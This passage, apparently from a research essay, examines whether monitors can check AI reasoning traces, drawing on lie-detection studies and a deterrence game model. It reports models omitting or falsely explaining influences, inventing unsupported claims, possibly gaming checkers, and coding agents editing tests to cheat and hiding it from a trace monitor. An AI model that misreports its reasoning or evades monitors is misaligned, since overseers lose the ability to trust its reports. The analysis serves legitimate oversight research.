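Asking a model what it relied on may not reveal an influence that its trace leaves out. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had eleven frontier models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on, or "none". When a user's suggestion had determined the answer, nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases.

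The other two named the suggestion more often, but they also named it in cases where it hadn't mattered. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of the cases where it had mattered and 65% of those where it hadn't. GPT-5.5 distinguished between these cases better, with rates of 55% and 23%. If a model credits every suggestion, the user learns almost nothing about which ones changed its answer.

The explanations models give after answering can also leave out what influenced them. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), falsely claiming that an expert had concluded a wrong option was correct made four models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases and the fourth in 6.4%.

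The input record alone can't refute a trace that denies or omits an influence. If a model claims that nobody suggested an answer, a monitor can search the record for a suggestion and mark the claim as contradicted if it finds one. But a model's claim that it didn't rely on any suggestion may be true even when the record contains one.

A trace can also mention an influence that the final answer leaves out. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b referred to the hint in 93% of traces and in none of its answers. The search is crude, since a trace can contain the word "professor" without indicating that the professor's opinion mattered, but stray keywords are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

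Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the trace itself. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. When they inserted a sentence into the trace saying that the model should avoid Einstein because it hated humans, the models usually left him out. Asked why, the models disclosed the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. Otherwise they gave different explanations, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

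When the inserted reason was milder, that fringe groups had misused Einstein's name, disclosure ranged from 14.2% to 70.9%. These rates seem to include some runs in which the model kept the expected name, which would make them too low. Even so, the model usually gave a false reason when asked, although anyone reading the traces would have found the real one at once.

### Checking from the record to the trace

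A reverse check works in the opposite direction from a claim check. The monitor lists the inputs in the record that could have mattered, then looks for each of them in the trace.

Police similarly check a suspect's account against the evidence they have. Vrij and Leal, in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (2026), give the example of a suspected shoplifter whom a camera filmed in the shop at the time of the theft. The suspect describes the rest of the day truthfully but doesn't mention the shop, and the footage reveals the omission. The suspect may be hiding the visit or may have forgotten it.

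Choosing what to list is the difficult part, because an agent's input record can be huge and a useful trace will leave out nearly all of it. A monitor could start with inputs that favour the answer the model gave, instructions that restrict what it did, evidence against its conclusion, and errors that blocked its work. In the supplier example, the monitor would list the remark about the boss, which favours the chosen supplier.

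Errors are the easiest to handle. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If a tool returns a missing-file error, a monitoring program can find the message and check whether the agent mentions the file. The program doesn't have to prove that the missing file influenced anything, because the user needs to know about it either way.

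A reverse check could find many more of these omissions than a claim check. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read, which a claim check can't catch. A program that compares the list of supplied files with the log of opened files could find every run where this happened.

A hidden reason for a choice is much harder to establish. The remark about the boss was in the prompt, but the agent might have picked the same supplier without it. A monitor that treats every unmentioned remark as a concealed influence will raise many false alarms. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models without special training almost never credited a hint when asked to explain their answers. Anthropic's Opus, reading the same transcripts, credited a user's suggestion almost every time, including in the half of cases where the suggestion had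 made no difference.

### Rerunning the model with one input changed

A developer can test whether an input mattered by running the model again without it. For example, when a user suggests answer B and the model answers B, Zhou and colleagues remove the suggestion, keep everything else the same, and run the model four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the model still answers B in zero or one of these reruns, and as not influential if it answers B in three or four. If it answers B in two, they leave the case out.

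Several reruns are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and even four can mislead. If the model would choose B half the time without the suggestion, the probability that c is 0 or 1 is (1 + 4)/16, or 31%. The rule would therefore quite often label the suggestion influential even if it had no effect.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues had a model judge whether people in stories from Reddit had behaved badly, using 50 runs with a user's stated opinion and 50 without it. They counted a story as a case of influence only if the opinion raised the model's rate of agreement with the user by more than 30 percentage points and the model had rarely given the user's answer without it.

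This shows that the opinion affects how the model answers a question, but not that it caused any one answer. If the model agrees with the user 10% of the time without the opinion and 40% of the time with it, roughly a quarter of the agreeing answers would have occurred anyway, and rerunning the model doesn't reveal which ones.

Removing one input at a time can also miss an influence. If two documents recommend the same supplier, the agent may still choose it when only one is removed, so neither document would seem to have an effect even though the choice depended on having at least one. The developer would have to remove both together. For an agent that has worked for hours, each rerun also requires a copy of the files and tools as they were at the time. Reruns therefore suit investigations of particular decisions better than routine monitoring.

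Even a proven influence may be harmless. For example, a user who mentions an airline's labour practices may well want the model to consider them. Adding a rerun to a reverse check can provide evidence that the trace left out something that changed the decision, but a person still has to judge whether the omission matters.

Reruns can also supply training data. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own answers, with the closing line corrected to match the results of the reruns. The balanced accuracy of its reports on whether a suggestion had mattered rose from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge suggestions in its trace, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the trace but was only 0.50 in the final answer.

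### Detecting an influence from a single run

A monitor usually sees only one run. OpenAI's intervention evaluations measure how well monitors work under this limit. Researchers change something in the model's input, determine whether its behaviour changed, and test whether a monitor can find the reason in the trace. OpenAI's 2025 set includes two other groups of evaluations, which test whether a monitor can identify the steps a model took to solve a problem and whether it can predict a property of the result, such as cheating.

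OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that was right about 87% of the time on both kinds of case would score 0.75. According to Duzan and Stickland, the models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across the whole set. On their own tests with casual remarks, the scores were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for the answer-position pattern and 0.81 for coding. On everyday choices, the monitor caught only 16% of real cases, so its failure to flag a case was not reliable evidence that the case was clear. That 16% is close to the score of 0.16, which implies that the monitor raised very few false alarms.

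OpenAI's monitors did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. Most of the benefit came from the new trace the model wrote before replying, and monitors that saw only the reply improved less. OpenAI describes this work as preliminary, but the result fits the evidence that models' traces reveal more than their answers.

The model's activations are another source of evidence. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to distinguish answers that a hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it. They labelled the cases by running three small open models with and without the hint, and excluded traces that mentioned it. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

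Probes applied at the end of the trace beat a monitor based on GPT-5-nano that read the prompt, the trace and the answer. Probes applied before the trace began did about as well as that monitor. This suggests that the hinted answer was often fixed before the models began to write an argument for it. GPT-5-nano is a small model, though, and a stronger one might have done better.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also show that an input can be present in the activations, as it can in the record, without deciding the answer. In two of the models, probes at the end of the trace identified the option the hint had named with more than 86% accuracy, even when the model had not followed the hint.

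Ivanova and colleagues' results cast doubt on how widely such probes would apply. On the Reddit stories, the best text monitor scored 0.825 and a simple probe scored 0.809 on a version of OpenAI's measure. When the researchers applied the same methods to a sarcasm-recognition task, monitors and probes both fell to about chance, although some probes did better on a related task involving a professor's opinion. Part of the drop came from cut-offs that did not suit the new task. The probes and monitors may also have been detecting hesitation, since a simple measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning did about as well as the best methods. A developer who wanted to rely on a probe would need to test it against reruns on each new kind of task.

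### Lies of omission in people

Interviewers can't rerun a suspect's afternoon with one event removed, and they often have no footage of it. Vrij and Leal tested whether the truthful parts of a liar's story can reveal that something is missing. They had 145 people follow a man through a city, where he collected a package from one person and handed it to another. One group then described everything, another left out the second meeting, and a third left out both meetings and the visit to the shopping centre where the first meeting took place.

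The researchers compared only the parts that everyone could describe truthfully. People who were hiding something gave more "common knowledge details", which are generic statements, for example that the man walked towards the park. The differences were large (d = 1.12 for the smaller omission and 1.30 for the larger one), which would be roughly 71% and 74% accuracy using the earlier conversion. The other five cues they tested showed no clear difference overall, including the number of details, which had differed in the earlier omission experiment.

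The proposed explanation for the generic statements is that people who are hiding something try to keep their stories simple, but participants' answers to a questionnaire about their strategies did not support it. There is little reason to expect the same sign in a trace. A person who leaves out a meeting knows about it and has to avoid mentioning it, while a model may leave out a remark without representing it as something to hide. Generic wording in a trace could equally come from an easy task or a summariser. The shoplifting example applies better to traces because it depends on the footage, not on how the suspect tells the story.

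## How informed liars adapt

Premise 4 is that claim checks keep working after a model has adapted to them. Research on people gives some idea of what this adaptation looks like. Many of the liars described so far did not know how their statements would be judged. Liars who do know can change their behaviour in response, which is called a countermeasure.

Countermeasures work well against demeanour cues because liars can imitate the cues. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, give the example of smiling. Truth tellers often smile out of genuine positive feeling, and liars copy them, so the examiner has to tell real smiles from fake ones. Checkable facts are harder to copy, because a liar who learns that the police want to see a card receipt still doesn't have one.

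### Forewarned speakers

Nahari and colleagues tested a warning in their mock-crime experiment with 44 liars and 43 truth tellers. Before participants wrote their statements, the researchers told half of them that someone would check how verifiable the statements were. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to give more verifiable details, which made lies easier to detect.

A likely reason is that honest people normally leave out most of what happened. Someone who bought a sandwich doesn't think to mention who was at the counter. Once honest people know such details matter, they can search their memory for more, while liars would have to invent them and hope nobody checks.

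The finding comes from about 22 people in each group (honest or lying, warned or not). The smaller difference in the Amsterdam replication by Verschuere and colleagues (d = 0.50, compared with 1.14) is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.98. One honest participant gave 43 verifiable details, and d fell to 0.46 without that statement, with an interval that included zero.

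The replication also warned everyone, so it shows that a difference remains when liars know about the check, but not that the warning made the difference larger. Verschuere and colleagues chose this version because the original experiment had found the largest effect when it warned participants.

In research on insurance claims, the Verifiability Approach separated honest claims from invented ones only when the claimants knew about it. The meta-analysis by Palena and colleagues gives some further support, since the size of the effect depended partly on whether people had been warned about the approach.

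The Amsterdam liars had ten minutes to prepare, and 82% of them said they had a strategy for appearing credible. They still rated the task's difficulty at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.4 for the truth tellers. So a liar who understands a check and has time to plan for it may still lack the material to pass it.

### Suspects who know the interviewer's technique

The Strategic Use of Evidence technique should be easier to defeat because it relies on guilty suspects not knowing what evidence the interviewer has. A thief who has read about the technique will suspect that a question about a briefcase means the police have found something on it. He can then admit touching the briefcase and give an innocent reason.

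In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), Luke and colleagues tested whether guilty suspects change their strategies when they know about the interviewer's tactics. Mock suspects took part in a simulated crime or a harmless equivalent, and some learned beforehand which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Informed guilty suspects adopted more forthcoming strategies than uninformed ones and reported planning for the interview differently. But they did not become as forthcoming as innocent suspects overall, and the researchers describe the change as relatively small.

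One reason may be that knowing the technique doesn't tell a suspect what the evidence is. The thief may contradict a fingerprint if he admits too little, or place himself in a shop where nobody had seen him if he admits too much. Innocent suspects don't face this choice, since they can describe what they did.

Suspects' accounts of their strategies are only a partial guide to their behaviour. *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?*, a student essay from the University of Gothenburg, compared the strategies reported by 299 guilty mock suspects with their interview transcripts. It identified 15 strategies, including staying close to the truth. The reports matched the transcripts for some strategies but not others, possibly because having a cover story, for example, is easy to see in a transcript, while giving detail can lead to many kinds of behaviour.

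### Adjusting as the evidence comes out

If the interviewer reveals the evidence in stages, even a guilty suspect who knows nothing about the technique may realise after the first piece that there could be more, and then stay closer to the truth.

An experiment with 86 students tested this idea. Guilty students carried a package between rooms on a campus and were told it contained bomb materials, while innocent students carried a book along the same route. Each trip had three stops and produced nine pieces of evidence, such as fingerprints and camera footage. Interviewers disclosed the evidence at the start, after the questions about each stop, or at the end.

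Guilty students contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones, with a d of 1.61 when the evidence was disclosed late, 0.93 when it was disclosed gradually and 0.65 when it was disclosed early. The researchers had expected guilty students to adjust during gradual disclosure. Instead, the difference seemed to be smaller than under late disclosure mainly because innocent students contradicted the evidence more. Perhaps they became wary when they heard there was evidence against them. The variation between the three methods was not statistically significant overall, and Granhag and colleagues' larger experiment found that staged disclosure worked best. It is therefore unclear how much either group adjusts.

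Interviewers can also try to make guilty suspects change strategy. In the Shift-of-Strategy approach, the interviewer points out where the suspect's account conflicts with the evidence, without making accusations, so that the suspect comes to think the interviewer is holding back some of what they know. The first test involved 300 people, all guilty of a mock crime with three parts. Interviewers had evidence about two parts and none about the third.

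Suspects whose interviewers challenged every contradiction at once revealed more about the third part than suspects whose interviewers only asked questions (d = 0.47). When interviewers challenged only severe contradictions, the difference was small and could have been due to chance (d = 0.18). Suspects in all groups tended to say less about the third part than about the others, so most did not become fully open.

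*Changing the Game* (Nyström, 2025) tested the approach again in a more complex mock crime with another 300 participants. Suspects again disclosed more than under direct questioning, including facts that the interviewer did not know. Novices who were taught the approach drew out more of the information they already had, but not significantly more new information.

Nyström also compared innocent and guilty participants. The University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information* reports that innocent participants disclosed just as much whether or not the interviewer presented evidence. This result is reassuring after the experiment with the packages, although how much people disclose is a different measure from how often they contradict the evidence.

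A guilty suspect who adjusts in this way gives the interviewer more true information but fewer contradictions to use as evidence of lying. The suspect has to guess what the interviewer knows and may reveal too much by overestimating it. A model with its whole input record in view has less need to guess.

### Coached liars

Verschuere and colleagues write that lie detection tools are notably vulnerable to faking. Methods that judge the content of a statement without verifying it may be especially vulnerable, since a liar who learns what examiners look for can try to include it.

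An experiment with participants of Lebanese, Mexican and South Korean origin tested this kind of coaching. Truth tellers described a trip they had made, and liars made one up. Beforehand, some participants learned about the Model Statement, an example of a detailed account that interviewers use to get people to say more, and some learned about three types of detail that examiners count. Complications are events that make a story less simple, such as a missed connection. Common knowledge details are generic statements, as in Vrij and Leal's experiment. Self-handicapping strategies are excuses for not giving information, such as having been asleep.

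The examiners calculated a score by dividing the number of complications by the total for all three types. A coached liar could raise the score by inventing a missed train and leaving out the excuses, and no one would check whether the story about the train was true. Yet the researchers found no evidence that coached liars sounded like truth tellers.

This suggests that even an easily understood criterion can be hard to meet in an interview, though coached liars with more practice or higher stakes might do better. The difficulty may be specific to people, who have to think up a complication and fit it into the story while they talk. A language model can write a plausible complication, such as a missed train, as easily as it writes anything else.

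### Lies built from real events

Liars can avoid most of the work of inventing a story by describing something that really happened. Leins, Fisher and Ross reported two studies in 2013 in which 67% and 86% of liars chose to base their false account on an event they had experienced.

Suppose a burglar says he spent Tuesday evening at his sister's house. He describes the meal, the film they watched and a call from their mother. All of this happened, but on Monday. He can give details because he remembers the evening, and his sister, the cinema listing and the phone company could confirm most of them. An investigator who checked ten details at random might find nothing wrong, but one who asked the phone company for the date of the call would discover the lie.

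In an experiment with 111 people, the false parts of otherwise truthful statements still differed from the true parts in richness of detail, clarity and plausibility. But lies were more detailed between truthful passages than between other lies, which suggests that the surrounding truth helps the liar. The researchers tried to help judges by having them compare parts of the same statement, but the results went against their hypothesis.

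Even liars told to invent an alibi often mix in some truth. In Amsterdam, 7 of the 32 liars with usable answers marked more than half of their statement as truthful. The measure was imprecise, since 13 of the 38 truth tellers marked less than half of theirs as truthful, perhaps because they misunderstood the task.

The closest equivalent in a trace is a real log entry about the wrong version of the work, such as a test run from before the agent's last edit. A monitor that only searches the record for matching words will miss this.

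### Firms that corrected only what the tax office could see

The liars in these experiments risked little more than a small bonus, but taxpayers, who have more at stake, can also adapt to a check. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador that reported less revenue on their tax returns than other sources indicated. The tax authority told the firms about the discrepancy and asked them to correct it.

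Firms that amended their returns raised their reported revenue, and when the authority had stated its own estimate, they matched it. They also raised their reported costs, which the authority could not check as easily, by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. A firm that added $100,000 of revenue would typically add $96,000 of costs, raising its taxable profit by only $4,000. At an illustrative tax rate of 25%, the government would collect $1,000 in extra tax instead of $25,000.

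Some of the added costs may have been real, because a firm that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But the match with the authority's estimate suggests that many firms corrected their returns only as far as they had to. The checks made reported revenue more accurate but barely changed the firms' tax.

This is the clearest warning for premise 4. A developer could see the share of failed claim checks fall to nearly zero and conclude that traces had become honest, when the model had only switched to false statements about motives, inferences or outside facts. To tell the difference, the developer would have to measure the misbehaviour itself, as the tax authority could by looking at total tax collected.

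### A game between a speaker and an investigator

Ioannidis and colleagues use game theory to work out when the possibility of a check deters lying. Their model has two players, a suspect and a judge. Only the suspect knows whether he is guilty. The judge starts with a prior probability b that he is innocent, based on her existing evidence.

The suspect makes either a precise statement, with checkable details, or a vague one. The model assumes that innocent suspects always make precise and true statements, so a vague statement reveals guilt and the judge convicts. After a precise statement, she can convict, acquit, or first check the statement at a cost c. A check gives the right result with probability r, its reliability, which is above one half. If the check was worth its cost, she acquits when it supports the statement and convicts when it does not.

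A guilty suspect who invents a precise lie loses λ in mental effort. A suspect whom the judge convicts after a failed check receives an additional penalty π, like a longer sentence for obstructing justice. The judge loses α if she convicts someone innocent. The payoffs below leave out the c that the judge loses whenever she checks.

| Outcome | Suspect's payoff | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, acquitted | 1 | 1 |
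| Innocent, convicted without a check | 0 | −α |
| Innocent, convicted after a failed check | −π | −α |
| Guilty and vague, convicted | 0 | 1 |
| Guilty with a precise lie, acquitted | 1 − λ | 0 |
| Guilty with a precise lie, convicted without a check | −λ | 1 |
| Guilty with a precise lie, convicted after a failed check | −λ − π | 1 |

Suppose a guilty suspect expects the judge to check every precise statement. With probability 1 − r, the check wrongly supports his lie and he receives 1 − λ. With probability r, it exposes the lie and he receives −λ − π. His expected payoff from lying is

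(1 − r)(1 − λ) + r(−λ − π) = 1 − r − rπ − λ.

A vague statement gives him 0. Certain checking therefore deters the lie when 1 − r − rπ − λ is below 0, which means

λ + rπ > 1 − r.

The left side is the cost of lying plus the expected penalty, and the right side is the chance that the lie succeeds. Ioannidis and colleagues write the same condition as λ > 1 − r(1 + π).

When the condition holds and checking takes little enough effort, some guilty suspects lie, the others stay vague, and the judge checks some of the precise statements. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. If all guilty suspects lied, the judge would check every precise statement and lying would not benefit them. She would have no reason to check if none of them lied, but then they could all lie safely.

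### A worked example

If b = 0.5, α = 1, c = 0.05, λ = 0, π = 1 and the reliability r is 0.8, the deterrence condition holds, because 0 + 0.8 is greater than 0.2.

Let p be the share of guilty suspects who risk a precise lie. Because half of all suspects are innocent, the probability that a precise statement comes from an innocent suspect is B = 1/(1 + p). The judge's expected payoff is B if she acquits without checking and r − αB(1 − r) − c if she checks, which here is 0.75 − 0.2B. She is willing to do either only when the two payoffs are equal, so B = 0.75/1.2 = 0.625 and p = 0.60.

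She has to check a share q of precise statements that makes lying and staying vague equally attractive to a guilty suspect. An unchecked lie gives him 1, and a checked one gives him 1 − r − rπ, or −0.6. Setting his expected payoff from lying, (1 − q) − 0.6q, equal to 0 gives q = 1/1.6, or about 0.63.

With r = 0.9, the same steps give p = 0.29 and q = 0.56. When checks are more reliable, fewer guilty suspects lie and the judge checks a smaller share of the precise statements. For 100 suspects, 50 of them guilty, the two cases compare as follows.

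| Expected number out of 100 suspects | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects who risk a precise lie | 30 | 14.7 |
| Statements the judge checks | 50 | 35.9 |
| Liars convicted after a check | 15 | 7.4 |
| Guilty suspects who go free | 15 | 7.4 |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The better check catches half as many liars, but fewer guilty suspects go free because more of them don't risk lying. A developer who judged claim checks by how many false claims they caught could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. But the number would also fall if liars had found a way around the check, as many of the Ecuadorian firms apparently did.

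Raising the penalty lets the judge deter lies with fewer checks, but it doesn't improve her average payoff. If π doubles to 2 while r stays at 0.8, she checks 42% of precise statements instead of 63%, and guilty suspects lie just as often as before. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that once the deterrence condition holds, only more reliable or cheaper checks improve her position.

The model leaves out the kind of lie the burglar told about his evening, because a guilty suspect in it either lies or is vague and cannot choose how much truth to mix in. Lowering r is one way to represent a lie built from real events, since a check will confirm most of what the suspect says. In this example, once r falls below 0.7, checking is no longer worthwhile for the judge, so she acquits everyone who makes a precise statement, and every guilty suspect makes one.

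### When invention costs nothing

For people, λ is usually above zero, because a detailed lie takes effort to invent and remember. A language model can produce false details as easily as true ones, so its λ may be close to zero. If λ is zero, the deterrence condition becomes rπ > 1 − r, so deterrence depends on the penalty π, which must be above 0.25 when r = 0.8 and above about 0.11 when r = 0.9.

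It is unclear what would count as a penalty for a model. A monitor that only records failed checks for later study imposes none. A developer might block the action or end the run, but this deters false claims only if the model anticipates that response and acts to avoid it. If λ and π are both zero, the condition becomes 0 > 1 − r, which is impossible however reliable the check is.

In the worked example, removing the penalty leads all 50 guilty suspects to make precise statements. The judge can then learn nothing about honesty from precision, so counting checkable details, as the Verifiability Approach does, becomes useless, but checking them still works. With r = 0.8, the judge checks all 100 statements, convicts 40 guilty suspects and lets 10 go free, compared with 15 when the penalty deterred some lies. She also convicts 10 innocent suspects instead of about 6 and makes twice as many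 checks. Overall, her average payoff falls only from 0.70 to 0.65.

So claim checks can still be useful without deterring lies, but a monitor can't rely on checking a sample of traces to keep the rest honest, and has to check every trace that matters. Software can do this more easily than the police can, if the checks are reliable and their cost is low. With r = 0.8 in this example, checking everything is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than 0.2.

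Two of the model's assumptions fit a court better than a monitor. One is that only guilty suspects are vague. Many honest traces contain few checkable claims, so a monitor can't treat vagueness as proof of misconduct. Ioannidis and colleagues consider a similar case, in which suspects have a right to silence and the judge can't hold their silence against them. Suspects' choices can still reveal something, but for intermediate values of b the cost of lying and the penalty no longer help, while greater reliability does.

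The other assumption is that the judge considers convicting an innocent suspect at least as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If 999 traces in 1,000 were honest, a judge with the payoffs in the example would accept every precise statement without checking it. For a developer, missing a dangerous agent could be far worse than stopping an honest one so that someone can take a second look. Such a developer would have reason to keep checking even when misconduct was rare.

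Ioannidis and colleagues also let guilty suspects confess in return for a lighter sentence. A suspect who lies gives up that benefit, so offering it deters lying in the same way as raising λ, the burden of inventing a lie. If a confession is worth k to the suspect, the deterrence condition becomes λ + k + rπ > 1 − r. When λ and the penalty π are both zero, k must exceed 1 − r, which is 0.2 for a check that is right 80% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Rewarding honest admissions, as OpenAI did in its work on confessions, could therefore deter false claims even when λ is zero, but only in a model that responds to the reward.

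## How models adapt when checks shape their training

A model can adapt to a claim check in three ways. The developer may base part of the training reward on the check, so the model learns to write whatever passes. The developer may instead use the check only to select among versions of the model, for example by releasing the one that fails least often. Or the model may learn about the check from text, such as a paper that describes it, and adjust its traces without being rewarded for it.

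Researchers have tested the first route most, including with checks that compare a model's claims with source material. They have tested the third with monitors that flag suspicious reasoning, but not with claim checks. They have barely tested the second. Premise 4 holds only if misrepresenting traces still fail claim checks more often than honest ones, whichever route the model takes.

### Rewards for the answer alone

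Rewarding a model only for its answers puts little pressure on it to write traces that anyone can check. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and compared its traces before and after.

The study used two measures. The first tested how much the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace off at successive points and comparing the probability of the model's answer with its probability given the full trace. The second tested whether the trace was complete by asking another model for the answer from the trace alone, then again with the question added, and counting how often the two answers agreed. The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage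 points.

On some tasks, the model's answer was effectively set before the trace began. For example, in a puzzle about rearranging a matrix, the trace shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well, so the trace was probably never necessary. Traces like these would contain little for a claim check to test.

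Outcome rewards can also make unsupported claims more common. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a model to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, and then summarise its evidence with citations. When training rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

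In one case, the model recommended a suitable diabetes drug and added, without a citation, that the drug had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The real figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. Some of the other uncited claims may have been true, but a doctor would have had no source to check them against.

### Rewards for accurate claims

Chen and colleagues then made the reward for a correct answer depend on the evidence summary. A small language model estimated the probability that each claim followed from the passage it cited. If any claim scored 0.7 or less, or had no citation, the model being trained received a penalty instead of the reward for a correct answer. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%.

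A different model, GPT-5.5, measured these rates, and two physicians found a similar gap in a sample of 300 claims, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the quirks of the checker used in training. The model also relied more on the passages it retrieved. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the model rewarded only for answers.

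The retrained chemistry model is a closer test of claims in a trace, because the medical check covered only the evidence summary and not the thinking before it. Li and colleagues, who had found that Chem-R invented 22.6% of the chemical groups it claimed, trained it further on 80,000 examples with the reward

0.1F + 0.4A + 0.4(1 − H/100) + 0.2G.

F rewards the right format, A rewards a correct answer, and H is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100. The model receives the A term only if its trace contains no fabricated claim. G rewards true claims. If a trace names v groups that pass the check and f that fail,

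G = 2 × min(v, 5)/5 × v/(v + f).

Suppose a trace leads to the right molecule and names three real groups and one invented one. G is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.9, and would be 1.2 without the invented group. Because of that group, the model loses 0.06 through G, a little more through H, and the whole 0.4 for its correct answer.

Fabrications fell from 22.6% to 4.3% of claimed groups, with no measured loss of performance. But Li and colleagues used the same checking program for training and evaluation. The program recognises only a fixed list of chemical terms, so part of the fall could come from the model switching to wording that the program misses. They also ran the training only once, on one model.

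In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had question-answering models list the documents they would use before reasoning from them. A language model judged whether the reasoning kept to that list and whether the documents supported it. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the share of traces judged faithful rose from 58.5% to 83.9% after training for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 35.8% to 53.1%. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the final faithfulness verdicts.

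In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced VERITAS, a method that rewards a search agent for reasoning from the documents it has just retrieved. They added this reward only after the first pass through the training data. The agent's average score for using its documents rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and its accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%.

When Zhou and colleagues applied the reward from the start, the score reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%. They interpret this as the agent gaming the reward. The evidence for that is thin, since accuracy was no lower than without the reward, and the agent may really have used its documents more. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume a higher score on a check means better work.

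### Ways to pass without being more informative

A model that learns to pass claim checks might read its inputs more carefully. It might also make vaguer claims, make true claims that have nothing to do with its decision, stop making claims, or commit to an answer early and then describe that answer accurately. Researchers have seen at least partial signs of these last four behaviors, though not always as a result of a claim check.

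Vagueness is the most obvious risk, because "the tests look broadly fine" is harder to refute than "all 44 tests passed". Chen and colleagues looked for vague hedging by counting specific medical terms, and found 2.3 per sentence with the conditional reward and 2.1 without it. They also found little sign that the model searched for answers it had already chosen or copied its sources. But when they doubled the weight on supported claims, they saw hedging, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Counting terms is a crude test, because "metformin may be relevant to diabetes" contains two specific terms but very little information.

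A better test is whether the model's claims cover what a reader needs to know. For each of 800 questions, physicians had listed the claims a good evidence summary should contain. The model's overlap with those lists rose from 58.7 to 82.6 on a 100-point scale under the conditional reward. A model that had switched to vague or irrelevant statements, or stopped making claims, would probably have scored worse.

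The chemistry model raises more concern that the claims in a trace are irrelevant to the answer. Among responses with a drafted structure, putting wrong group names in the retrained model's traces spoiled 1.8% of its correct answers, compared with the 5.7% that Li and colleagues found for the original model. After retraining, the claims were more accurate, but the answers depended on them even less. The reward may have encouraged this, since it gave credit for up to five true groups whether or not they were relevant to the answer.

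The G term discourages silence because a trace that names no groups gets no reward from it, but other rewards may not. Zhou and colleagues examined a search agent whose developers had added a reward for the correct format. The agent often started its next search without discussing the documents it had just found. It scored 0.363 for using its documents, compared with 0.608 for the version without the format reward, although its accuracy was slightly higher. A claim check that ignored traces without claims would have missed this silence, though no claim check caused it.

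A check may already have led one model to commit to its answer early. The retrained chemistry model wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of responses, up from 14%. On 11 of the 12 kinds of task, the checking program accepts any group in the molecule the model gives as its answer. A model could therefore choose a molecule, right or wrong, and describe it correctly without making any fabricated claims. Li and colleagues suggest the reward may have led the model to do this. Their measure doesn't record where in the trace the answer appears, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote the answer first. A check that accepted only what the input supports would close this loophole, but it would also reject groups the model had correctly inferred.

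### Penalties for suspicious thoughts

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, is the best-known warning about training on traces, though it concerns a different kind of check. It describes an OpenAI experiment in which coding agents had to make failing tests pass. The agents could edit the tests, although their instructions forbade it. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals.

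Agents rewarded only for passing tests learned to cheat and said so in their traces. By halfway through training, a monitor based on GPT-4o caught nearly all the cheating by reading the traces alone. Another agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

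OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives examples from both agents. The first wrote that a change "should skip all tests" and made it. The second discussed a counter in the code at length, then replaced a test's only assertion with a line that does nothing. Near the end, its trace mentioned adapting the test as one option, but a reader could easily have missed this among the possible repairs.

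A claim check might not have helped, because everything the second agent wrote about the code could have been accurate. The action log would have revealed the edit to the test, but the monitor in this experiment had no access to the agent's actions.

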